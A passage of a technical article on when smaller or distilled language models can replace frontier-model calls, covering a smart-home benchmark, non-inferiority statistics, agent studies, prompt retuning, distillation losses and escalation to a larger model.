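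The paper also estimates what share of calls specialised small models could take over in three open-source agents. The estimates are about 60 per cent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with agents as its staff, 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates ordinary desktop programs from screenshots. The authors judged which calls a small model could handle from the kinds of calls each agent makes, but they did not replace any calls or measure any results. The figures also count every call equally, and the remaining calls may be the most expensive or important.

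### Nine models in a smart home

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* has measurements from a working system, Wactorz, which lets people control a building by typing requests. Wactorz calls a model at five places, or call sites. The first picks one of four labels for what the user wants. The second picks one of ten labels for requests about managing the system, such as listing devices. The third, device control, converts requests such as "turn off the TV" into exact commands, and has to find the right device in a list of all those in the building. The fourth plans automations that keep running, such as a light that comes on whenever a door opens. The fifth writes the Python code for those plans.

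The researchers prepared 280 cases from two real installations, a home and an office, and ran nine models once on each case. Seven of the models ran locally at no charge per call. The other two were hosted models from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small, and Claude Sonnet 5, the study's frontier model. The table shows how many cases each model got right, and each column heading gives the number attempted in brackets.

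| Model | Intent (36) | Action label (28) | Device control (116) | Planning (50) | Code (50) | All (280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 18 | 20 | 39 | 4 | 12 | 93 (33.2%) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 22 | 22 | 72 | 15 | 18 | 149 (53.2%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33 | 26 | 59 | 26 | 19 | 163 (58.2%) |
| Gemma4 E2B | 30 | 25 | 65 | 23 | 17 | 160 (57.1%) |
| Gemma4 E4B | 33 | 27 | 95 | 25 | 40 | 220 (78.6%) |
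| Gemma4 12B | 31 | 25 | 111 | 38 | 42 | 247 (88.2%) |
| Gemma4 26B | 33 | 27 | 110 | 44 | 40 | 254 (90.7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 26 | 108 | 41 | 47 | 251 (89.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 26 | 115 | 42 | 50 | 267 (95.4%) |

The clearest gap is in writing code, where Sonnet 5 passed all 50 cases and Gemma4 26B, the best local model overall, passed 40. Most of Gemma's failures involve the framework's own conventions, even though the prompt explained the unusual rules with right and wrong examples. For instance, code that reads a sliding window of recent sensor values has to leave out a keyword that Python programmers would normally expect. Gemma passed two of the four cases that needed to read such a window. It passed every case in five other categories, which are mostly closer to ordinary Python.

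Haiku 4.5 passed 47 of the code cases, significantly more than Gemma (p = 0.039). The code call site therefore seems to need a better model than the local ones, but not necessarily a frontier model.

The planning and code scores call for some caution because the benchmark shortened the deployed prompts for those two call sites, which run to several hundred lines. It also passed any code that compiled and defined the right functions, whether or not the code would have worked.

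### Does the small model match?

The study compares Gemma4 26B with Sonnet 5 case by case and reports no statistically significant difference at four of the five call sites. That is correct, but it doesn't show that Gemma is no worse. The last column below gives $U$, the largest plausible loss, calculated from the study's counts.

| Call site | Only Gemma right | Only Sonnet right | McNemar p-value | Largest plausible loss |
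|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 10.7 points |
| Action label | 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 6.5 points |
| Device control | 0 | 5 | 0.062 | 7.4 points |
| Planning | 7 | 5 | 0.774 | 7.4 points |
| Code | 0 | 10 | 0.002 | 29.3 points |

With a 5-point margin, Gemma would not pass at any call site. At device control it lost 5 cases out of 116, or 4.3 points, and the true loss could plausibly be as high as 7.4. All five discordant cases favoured Sonnet, and the study itself puts the missing significance down to too few cases. At the intent call site the two models' scores differ by a single case, but 36 cases are so few that a loss of more than 10 points is still plausible. (The formula is rough with numbers this small.)

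More testing would settle some of this, but perhaps not device control. If the true loss there is 4.3 points, a test would need about 5,400 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of a pass at a 5-point margin. Deciding whether a loss of about 4 points is acceptable would be more practical.

### Acting on the wrong device

In 39 of the 116 device-control cases, the request is for something the building doesn't have, and the right response is an empty list of commands. Gemma4 E2B sent a command anyway in 34 of these (87.2 per cent). The prompt includes the warning "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing", which evidently had little effect on this model.

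The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, got all of the same 39 cases right, but only because it returned an empty list for all 116 cases. Its entire score at this call site comes from those 39.

Of the two other Qwen models, the 2B version acted on 26 of the 39 impossible requests, while the 4B version returned nothing for 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out. The 2B version has the higher accuracy, but a householder might reasonably prefer the 4B version because a door that unlocks by mistake is more dangerous than a light that stays off. Wrong actions therefore need a separate limit, as missed fraud reports do at the support desk.

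Across all the models, 53 of the 70 commands sent in response to impossible requests named a real device in the building, but not the one the user had asked for. A safeguard that rejects any command naming an unknown device would therefore have blocked less than a quarter of these errors.

### Which calls to keep on the frontier model

The study then uses the scores to compare ways of dividing the work.

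| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost of 280 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 everywhere | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models elsewhere | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 for planning and code, local models elsewhere | 92.5% | $0.56 |
| Best local model at each call site | 91.8% | $0 |
| Gemma4 26B everywhere | 90.7% | $0 |
| Haiku 4.5 everywhere | 89.6% | $3.06 |

Device control accounts for 81 per cent of the cost of using Sonnet everywhere, because each prompt lists every device in the building and averages about 28,000 tokens. Gemma4 12B gets 95.7 per cent of device control cases right, so the most expensive call site is not the one that most needs a strong model. Moving device control to a local model produces most of the saving.

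The 91.8 per cent for the all-local arrangement is a little inflated, because the study picked the best local model for each call site on the same cases it used for scoring. The gain over using Gemma4 26B at every call site is only 3 cases in 280. The totals also weight each call site by its number of test cases, not by how often a real building uses it.

Gemma4 26B scored higher than Sonnet at planning, so only the code needs to go to Sonnet. The study's table does not include this arrangement, but adding up the scores gives 94.6 per cent for $0.42, which is cheaper and slightly more accurate than using Sonnet for planning as well. This assumes that Sonnet writes equally good code from Gemma's plans, which nobody has tested.

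The researchers tested three arrangements on the live system in one of the buildings. A person judged whether each request had its intended effect, whether anything else in the building had changed, and whether the reply was true. The researchers left out three cases that ran into faults elsewhere in the system. Using Sonnet for every step scored 39 of 43. Using Sonnet only for planning and code scored the same, at 28 per cent of the cost. The all-local system scored 35.

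The two systems had equal totals but differed on individual requests. Sonnet alone failed to turn off the living-room lights after two minutes because it labelled the request as conversation. It also switched on every light in the house in response to a request about a door sensor that did not exist. The cheaper arrangement handled both requests correctly, so the all-Sonnet system must have been the only one to get at least two others right. With at least four discordant cases in 43, the largest plausible loss is at least 7.7 points. The trial is good evidence that the cheaper arrangement works about as well, but it is too small to rule out a loss of more than 5 points, and the single judge knew which system was running.

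### Calls that depend on each other

The live trial was worth doing because a model can do well at one step and still make the next one fail. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, tested all 81 pairings of nine models as planner and solver on HotpotQA questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, got 31.71 per cent right in both roles, while Opus as solver with the much smaller Ministral 3 8B as planner got 74.27 per cent. As planner, Opus often answered from memory, and the solver then never used its search tools. A firmer prompt might well have fixed this, but a team that chose the planner by general ability would have chosen Opus, which was the worst planner tested.

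The role that needs the stronger model also varies between kinds of work. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested pairs of models as planner and executor in five domains. For software repair, GPT-5.4 as planner with the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points higher than expected for teams using only one of the models at the same cost. With the roles swapped, the pair scored 8.1 points lower than expected. On questions about financial documents, the pairing hardly mattered.

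Some evidence suggests that these interactions are not typical. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) relies on the observation that improving one part of a system often improves the whole, which would make separate tests a fair guide. It is sensible to use separate tests to find candidates, then run the whole system with them before switching.

### What makes a call easy to hand over

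In the smart home, the local models did best where the output was a label or a short list of commands, and worst where they had to write code for an unfamiliar interface. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found a similar pattern in *AgentFloor*, which compared 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with GPT-5 on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. They used a 10-point margin registered in advance. The table shows the open-weight model with the best overall score.

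| Level | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 | No worse within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% | Yes |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% | Yes |
| Two tool calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% | Not shown |
| Choosing a branch from a result | 53.3% | 51.1% | Not shown |
| Combining conflicting sources | 40.0% | 42.2% | Not shown |
| Long plans with lasting constraints | 0% | 10.2% | No, GPT-5 is better |

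Over all the levels, the two models scored 60.0 and 59.6 per cent, which is within the margin for equivalence. The overall result doesn't show the loss on long plans, though GPT-5 is hardly usable there either. The tie also depends on one marking rule. GPT-5's nine failures at the lowest level all came from a single task, in which a keyword check rejected its paraphrases. Karmakar and Chatterjee treat these as real failures because smaller models passed the same check, but a paraphrase isn't obviously a worse answer. If those nine had passed, GPT-5 would have been 3 points ahead overall.

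Small models also have trouble with strict formats. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models, nearly all open-weight, in an agent that examines databases. The success rate was 83.2 per cent for planning, which requires a single database statement, and 38.8 per cent for data analysis, which requires both a formatted answer and a report that cites its evidence. According to the paper, success rates follow the number of strictly formatted objects a model must produce more closely than the apparent difficulty of the question. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) likewise found that small models were much worse at tasks that require calling tools than at deciding who should approve a request. They often looked up the available tools and then stopped, or filled in the parameters wrongly.

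Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in success over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure spoils the result, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Models with 98 and 99.5 per cent accuracy are hard to tell apart on one step, but over 20 steps their success rates are 67 and 90 per cent. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to argue for breaking long tasks into short parts that someone can check separately. Real agents sometimes recover from a mistake, so the formula can overstate the difference.

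### Why size is a poor guide

Larger models usually did better in the smart home, but Qwen3.5 4B did worse than the 2B version at device control. In AgentFloor, the 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 succeeded on 24 per cent of single tool calls, compared with 84 per cent for the 8-billion version. In the database agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model passed all 30 runs and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model passed 10.

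Some of these reversals probably have little to do with ability. One Mistral model in AgentFloor got 93 per cent of single tool calls right but only 16 per cent of two-call sequences. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that a mismatch in the tool-calling format caused the drop. The parameter count can also be misleading, since Gemma4 26B uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token.

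Very small models tend to fail at agent work. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with 2 billion parameters completed 8 of 75 attempts (10.7 per cent), while models with 4, 9 and 27 billion completed 77.3, 80.0 and 98.7 per cent. Above 2 billion parameters, it makes sense to try several model families of similar size before moving to a larger model.

### Retuning the prompt before rejecting a model

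A prompt tuned for a large model can make a small one look much worse than it is. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar, using a score out of 100 that penalises wrong corrections more than missed errors. Qwen3-8B scored 52.28 with a prompt tuned for it and 23.64 with one tuned for Gemini, because the Gemini prompt led it to miss far more errors.

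The effect is usually smaller than that. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), giving a model a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) cites earlier findings that prompts carry over better from small models to large ones than from large to small. In its own tests on chess puzzles, one model's prompt improved all seven other models, but another model's prompt made five others worse.

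Worked examples are worth trying first. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), they helped more than any other change to the prompt, though they also lengthen it, which slows down a call that runs on every request. Models that had been rejecting too many valid requests improved the most. Qwen3.5 4B had the same fault in device control, ignoring 56 of 77 valid requests. All nine models in the device control study received the same prompts, so Qwen3.5 4B may deserve another attempt.

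Each model needs its own changes. On one AgentFloor task, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model called the right tools but then wrote its answer as plain text instead of submitting it. A one-line instruction to use the submission tool raised its score from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. The same instruction had no effect on four other models. A prompt that divided the work into planning, execution and submission lowered the scores of all four models that received it, and the Ministral model's fell by 33 points.

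The fault can also be in the software around the model. About three-quarters of the failures that Bozoğlan and colleagues analysed came after the model had used a tool. Some models supplied every value the server required but put them under the wrong names, such as "reason" instead of "rationale". The team made five changes to the server, mostly so that it would accept inputs that were almost correct, without changing the models or prompts. One 8-billion-parameter model went from 10 successful runs out of 30 to 24, and another from 0 to 21. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, because the team retested models that had scored badly, and some of the earlier scores combined runs under different settings. In another case, a 3-billion-parameter model failed all five planning runs because the computer was short of memory, and passed all five after the team limited how much text the model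 could hold.

This suggests reading a sample of the failed outputs before rejecting a small model. If the content is right but the format is wrong, the team can fix the prompt or the parser and test again on fresh cases.

### Failures that remain

Some gaps between small and large models remain even with better prompts and software. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two models of 9 billion parameters with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing code. On the easier of two task sets, the better small model, Tmax-9B, solved 55.1 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and GLM-5.2 solved 72.8 per cent. On the harder set, the figures were 31.5 and 62.3 per cent. They also tried four programs for connecting the models to the computer. Depending on the program, the gap on the easier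 set ranged from 18 to 37 percentage points, so Tmax-9B was well behind with all four.

Repeated attempts helped. With 32 tries at each of the easier tasks, Tmax-9B solved 84 per cent of them at least once, and GLM-5.2 solved 92 per cent. In practice, though, something has to pick out the correct attempt. GLM-5.2 picked a correct one for 64.6 per cent of tasks and Tmax-9B for 55.4 per cent when choosing from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, the other small model. Choosing at random would have given 42 per cent.

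Judging attempts is an exception to the rule that short outputs are easy. The model gives only one number for each attempt, but it has to read a long log of commands and work out whether they did what the task required. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded. It was no better at predicting its own results. On another task, it put its chance of success at 88 per cent and then failed all 32 times.

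## Training a small model on a frontier model's outputs

If a small model still falls short after a team has improved its prompt and the software around it, the team can train the model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. The support desk doesn't need this to sort messages, because a classifier can learn from the thousands its staff have already sorted. Distillation is more useful for work without ready-made answers, such as summarising a long complaint for the clerk handling it.

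### From logged inputs to a tested student

The team first collects inputs, ideally from its own logs, and has the teacher answer them. In Chaganti's *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model wrote short summaries of 500 news articles and gave each article five labels, for things like tone and urgency.

Next, the team filters the answers. Chaganti dropped six that broke the required format. A team that has true answers for its training inputs can be stricter. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual filter for reasoning tasks. For an input $x_i$ with true answer $y_i$, the teacher writes out its working $\hat r_i$ and then an answer $\hat y_i$, and the team keeps only the cases where the answer is right:

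$$D = \{(x_i, \hat r_i, \hat y_i) : \hat y_i = y_i\}$$

Keeping only the frontier model's outputs that have correct final answers still lets in flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It also removes more hard cases than easy ones, so the small model gets few examples of the tasks the frontier model does badly.

The team trains the student on the remaining answers and tests it on inputs kept out of training. The test inputs need correct labels from people who know the task, because a student graded against the teacher's answers could never score higher than the teacher.

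The teacher's answers can also be less accurate than the information inside the model would allow. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher algebra questions with five choices, and it got 45 per cent right. A small classifier trained to read the answer from the teacher's internal activations got 52 per cent right. Students trained on this classifier's predictions did better on four benchmarks than students trained on the teacher's own answers. The method needs access to the teacher's activations, which companies that sell frontier models don't provide.

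### Matching text or matching probabilities

Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The simplest loss treats the teacher's answer as text to reproduce. If the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student gives to each token after the input $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6.

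The text leaves out how close the decision was. For the message "You charged me twice and I want it back", the teacher might give 60 per cent to billing and 40 per cent to refunds, but its written answer is just "billing". A student can learn from the full set of probabilities instead:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

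Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models often don't release the models' next-token probabilities, and that models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond. A company that distils from a frontier model will therefore usually have to train the small model to reproduce the frontier model's text.

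If the training cases have true labels, the student can learn from both sources, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{true}}$$

### Having the teacher mark the student's attempts

In ordinary distillation, the student practises continuing text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this mismatch by having the student write an attempt and the teacher score every token of it. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, give the common form of the loss, averaged over inputs and attempts:

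$$L_{\text{on}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad A_t = \log\frac{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The tokens $y_t$ now come from the student, and each update treats $A_t$ as a fixed number. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, $A_t$ is 1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, $A_t$ is −2.30 and training makes it less likely.

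*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how much students gain from this. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were smaller models from the same family. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of maths problems when the models answer without a long reasoning phase. The teacher scored 59.5 per cent.

| Student | One attempt, before training | One attempt, after training | At least one success in 32 or 48 attempts, before training |
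|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.7% | 54.9% | 73.6% |
| 1.7B | 29.4% | 44.0% | 64.6% |
| 0.6B | 4.8% | 32.8% | 51.2% |

Every student improved, but the smaller ones stayed further below the teacher. In all 27 combinations of student, problem set and training method, the trained student solved a smaller share of problems in one attempt than the untrained student could solve at least once in many attempts. The gains came mostly from problems the student could already solve sometimes.

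Before training a student model, a team can estimate a rough upper limit on its performance after training by running it many times on each test problem. Tmax-9B solved many more of its command-line tasks in 32 attempts than in one, so it looks like a good candidate for training if this method also works outside mathematics.

With long reasoning, the small students largely lost the ability to stop. The 0.6B model finished its reasoning within the length limit in 61 per cent of responses before training and in about 2 per cent late in training. The right value often appeared early in the unfinished text, but the model kept writing. A team that looked only at the final score would conclude that the model couldn't do the mathematics, so the number of outputs that hit the limit is worth checking.

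Training a student model on reused attempts can work better than collecting fresh ones throughout training. Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary on-policy distillation, which uses fresh attempts, with a version that takes less compute because it collects attempts from the untrained student once and reuses them. Reusing attempts gave better results for 14 of 17 pairs of teacher and student. For one 1.7-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on competition problems rose from 9.0 to 26.2 per cent with fresh attempts and to 39.8 per cent with reused ones. Fresh attempts justified the extra compute only when the teacher and student already favoured much the same tokens.

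The strongest teacher may also be the wrong one for a very small student. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most useful training signal for a 0.6-billion-parameter student came from a copy of the student with a correct solution in its prompt. A 1.7-billion-parameter student got a more useful signal from an 8-billion-parameter teacher on one task. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such self-teaching as an option when a stronger teacher is too costly or unavailable.

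### What distillation adds

Distilling reasoning became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek released small models trained on the outputs of R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to Chaganti, many replications followed, mostly in mathematics and code, with student models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By 2026, researchers were using R1's students as teachers, including Chaganti's 8-billion-parameter teacher.

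The gains can be very large if the student starts with almost no ability at the task. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on the harder problems in a set called MATH.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
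|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The worked solutions accounted for nearly all of the gain on the easier problems, but on the harder ones they added only 1 to 5 points more than bare answers did. The starting score of 0.76 per cent probably understates the student's ability, because the student was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

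The result is also weaker evidence for frontier teachers than it looks. In the paper's main experiments, the same 3B student reached about 57 per cent on GSM8K and 15 per cent on MATH when trained on solutions from an open 7-billion-parameter model, which was also trained on R1's outputs. That teacher scored 87 and 62 per cent, so even on the easy GSM8K problems the student was far from an acceptable substitute for it.

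A student that already follows instructions has less to gain, and training can make it worse. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained six instruction-trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on teachers' worked solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In most of the comparisons, the students scored lower than they had before training. Earlier studies had missed this because they compared distilled students only with one another. The researchers also tested 15 other reasoning tasks, chosen because the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Distillation usually helped on these tasks, but on four or five it had little effect or lowered scores.

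The first comparison should therefore be with the untrained student, but it is easy to beat. Chaganti credits distillation only with gains beyond those from two simpler methods, putting two or three worked examples in the prompt and constraining the output to the required format. The student was a 0.6-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. Three language models graded the outputs for 93 articles.

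| Version | Summary checks passed | Summaries faithful to the article | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 56.3% | 69.9% | 47.9% |
| With constrained output | 58.2% | 73% | 48.2% |
| With examples in the prompt | 70.2% | 82.8% | 58.5% |
| Distilled student | 75.1% | 73.1% | 55.3% |
| Teacher | 88.6% | 95.7% | 67.7% |

The distilled student closed 58 per cent of the gap in summary quality between the untrained model and the teacher. Putting examples in the prompt gave about three-quarters of the same improvement without any training. Distillation's remaining advantage of 4.9 points is probably real (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 8.2). Prompting did slightly better on labels overall and far better on tone labels, getting 75 per cent right compared with 34 per cent for distillation. It also produced fewer summaries containing claims that weren't in the article.

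The distilled model took 0.8 seconds per article and the teacher took 39, but every version of the small model was about as fast as the distilled one. People often credit distillation with savings that come from using a smaller model.

Chance affects how well a student this small performs. Chaganti trained the student three times with different random seeds, and its accuracy on tone ranged from 12 to 58 per cent. A team that trains only one student could reject a workable substitute, or accept one whose good result it can't reproduce.

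### How far a student can shrink

Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, measured how performance on one narrow task changes with the student model's size and the amount of training data. The task was to sort synthetic financial headlines into 35 classes, such as product recalls and changes of chief executive. To make the students, they cut layers and parts of layers out of Qwen3-32B and retrained what was left on the original model's answers.

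The best training material included the teacher's reasoning as well as its label. The reasoning has many more tokens than the label, so in a plain sum it swamps the part that matters. Ghita and colleagues averaged the loss over each part separately and gave the two averages equal weight:

$$L = 0.5\,\bar\ell_{\text{label}} + 0.5\,\bar\ell_{\text{reasoning}}$$

With this loss, a student cut in one step to 16 per cent of the teacher's size (5.2 billion parameters) reached an F1 score of 0.713, averaged over the classes. Cutting in four stages and retraining after each one raised the score to 0.776. Students of the same size that trained small add-on modules on labels alone reached 0.525.

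The four-stage student scored slightly higher at 16 per cent of the original size than at 79 per cent, but the last stage used 200,000 training examples and the first only 25,000. More data made up for fewer parameters only up to a point, since a student cut to 5 per cent fell to 0.643 even with 400,000 examples.

These scores measure agreement with the teacher, since the test labels are the teacher's own answers. When Ghita and colleagues retrained the full-size teacher on its own outputs, it scored 0.847. The smallest four-stage student falls 0.22 short of a perfect score, and about 0.15 of that gap comes from the training and only 0.07 from shrinking the model. Part of the 0.15 may not reflect errors, because the training answers came from the teacher's reasoning mode and the test labels from its quick mode. Even in reasoning mode, the teacher agreed with labels from another session only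 about 88 per cent of the time. Testing the students on a few hundred headlines labelled by experts would have shown whether their disagreements with the teacher were errors.

### When a student beats its teacher

Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, divide the cases in a task into student-favoured ones, where the student's error is no larger than the teacher's, and teacher-favoured ones, where it is larger. With $R$ for each group's contribution to the average error, the difference between student $S$ and teacher $T$ is

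$$R(S) - R(T) = \underbrace{\left[R_{\text{SF}}(S) - R_{\text{SF}}(T)\right]}_{\le 0} + \underbrace{\left[R_{\text{TF}}(S) - R_{\text{TF}}(T)\right]}_{\ge 0}$$

The student does better overall if its lead on the first group outweighs its deficit on the second. When answers are either right or wrong, this means comparing the counts of discordant cases, as in McNemar's test. The equation is just an accounting identity, and the useful part is how Feng and colleagues apply it.

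The method first trains the student and the teacher on the true labels. Then, for each example, it sets the weight on imitating the teacher to $L_S/(L_S+L_T)$, where $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. If the student's loss is three times the teacher's, three-quarters of the weight goes to imitation. Where the student is better, most of the weight stays on the true label, so the student doesn't learn the teacher's mistakes. The student also learns from saved earlier versions of the teacher, which are easier to match.

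A 3-billion-parameter student trained this way beat its 8-billion-parameter teacher at picking out medical terms in Japanese text, with an F1 of 0.711 against 0.667. Across the cases in this task, the student's leads totalled 33.3 points of F1 and its deficits totalled 20.4. Over all six medical tasks, it scored slightly lower than the teacher, at 0.763 against 0.773. Feng and colleagues used each student's best checkpoint and mention no separate development set, so some of the narrow wins may be luck.

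The result here, too, depends on the comparator. The same 8B teacher averaged only 0.462 before its own training on the tasks, 30 points below the student.

A student can outperform its teacher partly because it also learns from true labels. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise particles from collider data, using both true labels and a teacher's probabilities. All five students of the weakest teacher beat it with about a tenth of its parameters. None matched the strongest teacher, but that teacher's students were better than the weakest teacher's. The students also copied mistakes that only their own teacher made.

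A student can also outscore its teacher in mathematics. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student trained with an improved form of on-policy distillation scored 76.1 per cent over six tests, compared with 73.8 per cent for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The result is less surprising than the sizes suggest, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. With standard on-policy distillation, the student scored below the teacher.

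### Notes instead of training

A teacher can also help a smaller model without training it. In Ozdayi and Wadhwa's *Artifact Distillation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved practice problems and wrote reusable notes on its methods. When it got a problem wrong, it received the right answer and wrote new notes. Each note has a body and a trigger, which states when the note applies. The smaller model first sees the problem and a list of the triggers, picks the notes that look useful, and answers in a fresh call with the full text of those notes.

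Ozdayi and Wadhwa tested the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 119 new problems of four kinds, with five runs each, and compared it with the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku with notes | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial puzzles | 58.7% | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| Matching table columns | 49.8% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 67.6% | 66.6% | 87.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 55.9% | 55.2% | 58.6% |

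The notes helped where the same method applied to many problems and Haiku tended to skip a step. On the column task, for example, Haiku matched too few columns without them. The notes did not help with the word puzzles, because Haiku already tried the suggested trick in 87 per cent of its answers. In mathematics, the notes described techniques too narrow to come up again.

Longer prompts also reduce the saving. The notes raised Haiku's cost for 1,000 column-matching problems from $2.60 to $8.90, close to the $10.00 that Sonnet costs without notes. The saving was larger on the spatial puzzles, where Haiku with notes cost $6.70 and Sonnet cost $11.20. However, about 30 problems of each kind are too few to be sure that Haiku was really better.

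One advantage of notes for a support desk is that a manager can read them and correct one when the refund policy changes. But tidying the notes can make them less helpful. When another call to Opus removed duplicates and trivial notes, Haiku's overall gain fell from 7.1 points to 3.9, partly because the repetition and worked examples had been helping it.

### What a good result proves

If a distilled student passes a non-inferiority test on held-out cases with true labels, a model of that size is sufficient for inputs like those. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the student was trained.

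The student may have become much worse at everything else. The headline classifier's full teacher scored 83.6 per cent on MMLU, the broad exam, while the version at 16 per cent of its size scored 26.9 per cent. Guessing would give about 25 per cent. Performance can also fall on tasks close to the trained one. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that learned chemistry from a 14-billion-parameter teacher gained 6.5 points on its trained task but lost 3.9 and 5.0 points on two broader chemistry tests. These losses matter to a support desk only once it adds a new kind of request to the same model.

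Rare inputs can be a problem even within the task. Chaganti's student was more faithful than the untrained model on long articles, but on the 22 short ones only 55 per cent of its summaries were faithful, down from 64 per cent before training. When it had little text to summarise, it filled the summary with invented detail. The sample is small, but a short complaint to the support desk could easily have the same effect. Testing the student on the task also doesn't show whether it has lost its safety training or inherited unwanted traits from the teacher.

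A student model that performs well also doesn't show that the company could have done without the teacher. Feng and colleagues' student averaged 0.655 after training on true labels alone and 0.763 with the teacher's help. The company can stop using the large model for daily traffic, but it needed that model once and may need it again when its products or policies change. To find out whether the task needs a frontier teacher, the company can train the same student on human labels or a weaker teacher's answers and compare the results. Ghita and colleagues chose a 32-billion-parameter teacher because it did about as well on their headlines as one with 405 billion.

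Some providers restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models, especially competing ones, so a company should check the terms before collecting answers. Allouah and colleagues note that providers also hide their models' full reasoning or replace it with a summary. The student model in their study still learned from the summaries, though less than from full reasoning.

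## Passing only the uncertain cases to the larger model

A substitute sometimes fails a non-inferiority test because of a small share of its cases. Suppose the support desk's classifier is 4 points less accurate than the frontier model, and nearly all of the difference comes from the tenth of messages that the classifier is least sure about. The company can't say that sorting messages doesn't need the frontier model, but it may be able to say this about nine messages in ten if it uses escalation, where the classifier sorts those messages and passes the rest to the frontier model.

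This weaker claim is often easier to defend. The company can test it like any other substitution, by treating the classifier and its escalation rule as one system. An escalated message gets the same frontier model's answer in both systems, so it can be discordant only through random variation between runs. If escalation cuts the discordant share from 8 to 4 per cent, a test with a 3-point margin and no true loss needs about 275 messages instead of 550. The company also has to report how many messages it escalates, because a system that escalated every message would pass the test even though the frontier model had answered all of them.

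### Routers and cascades

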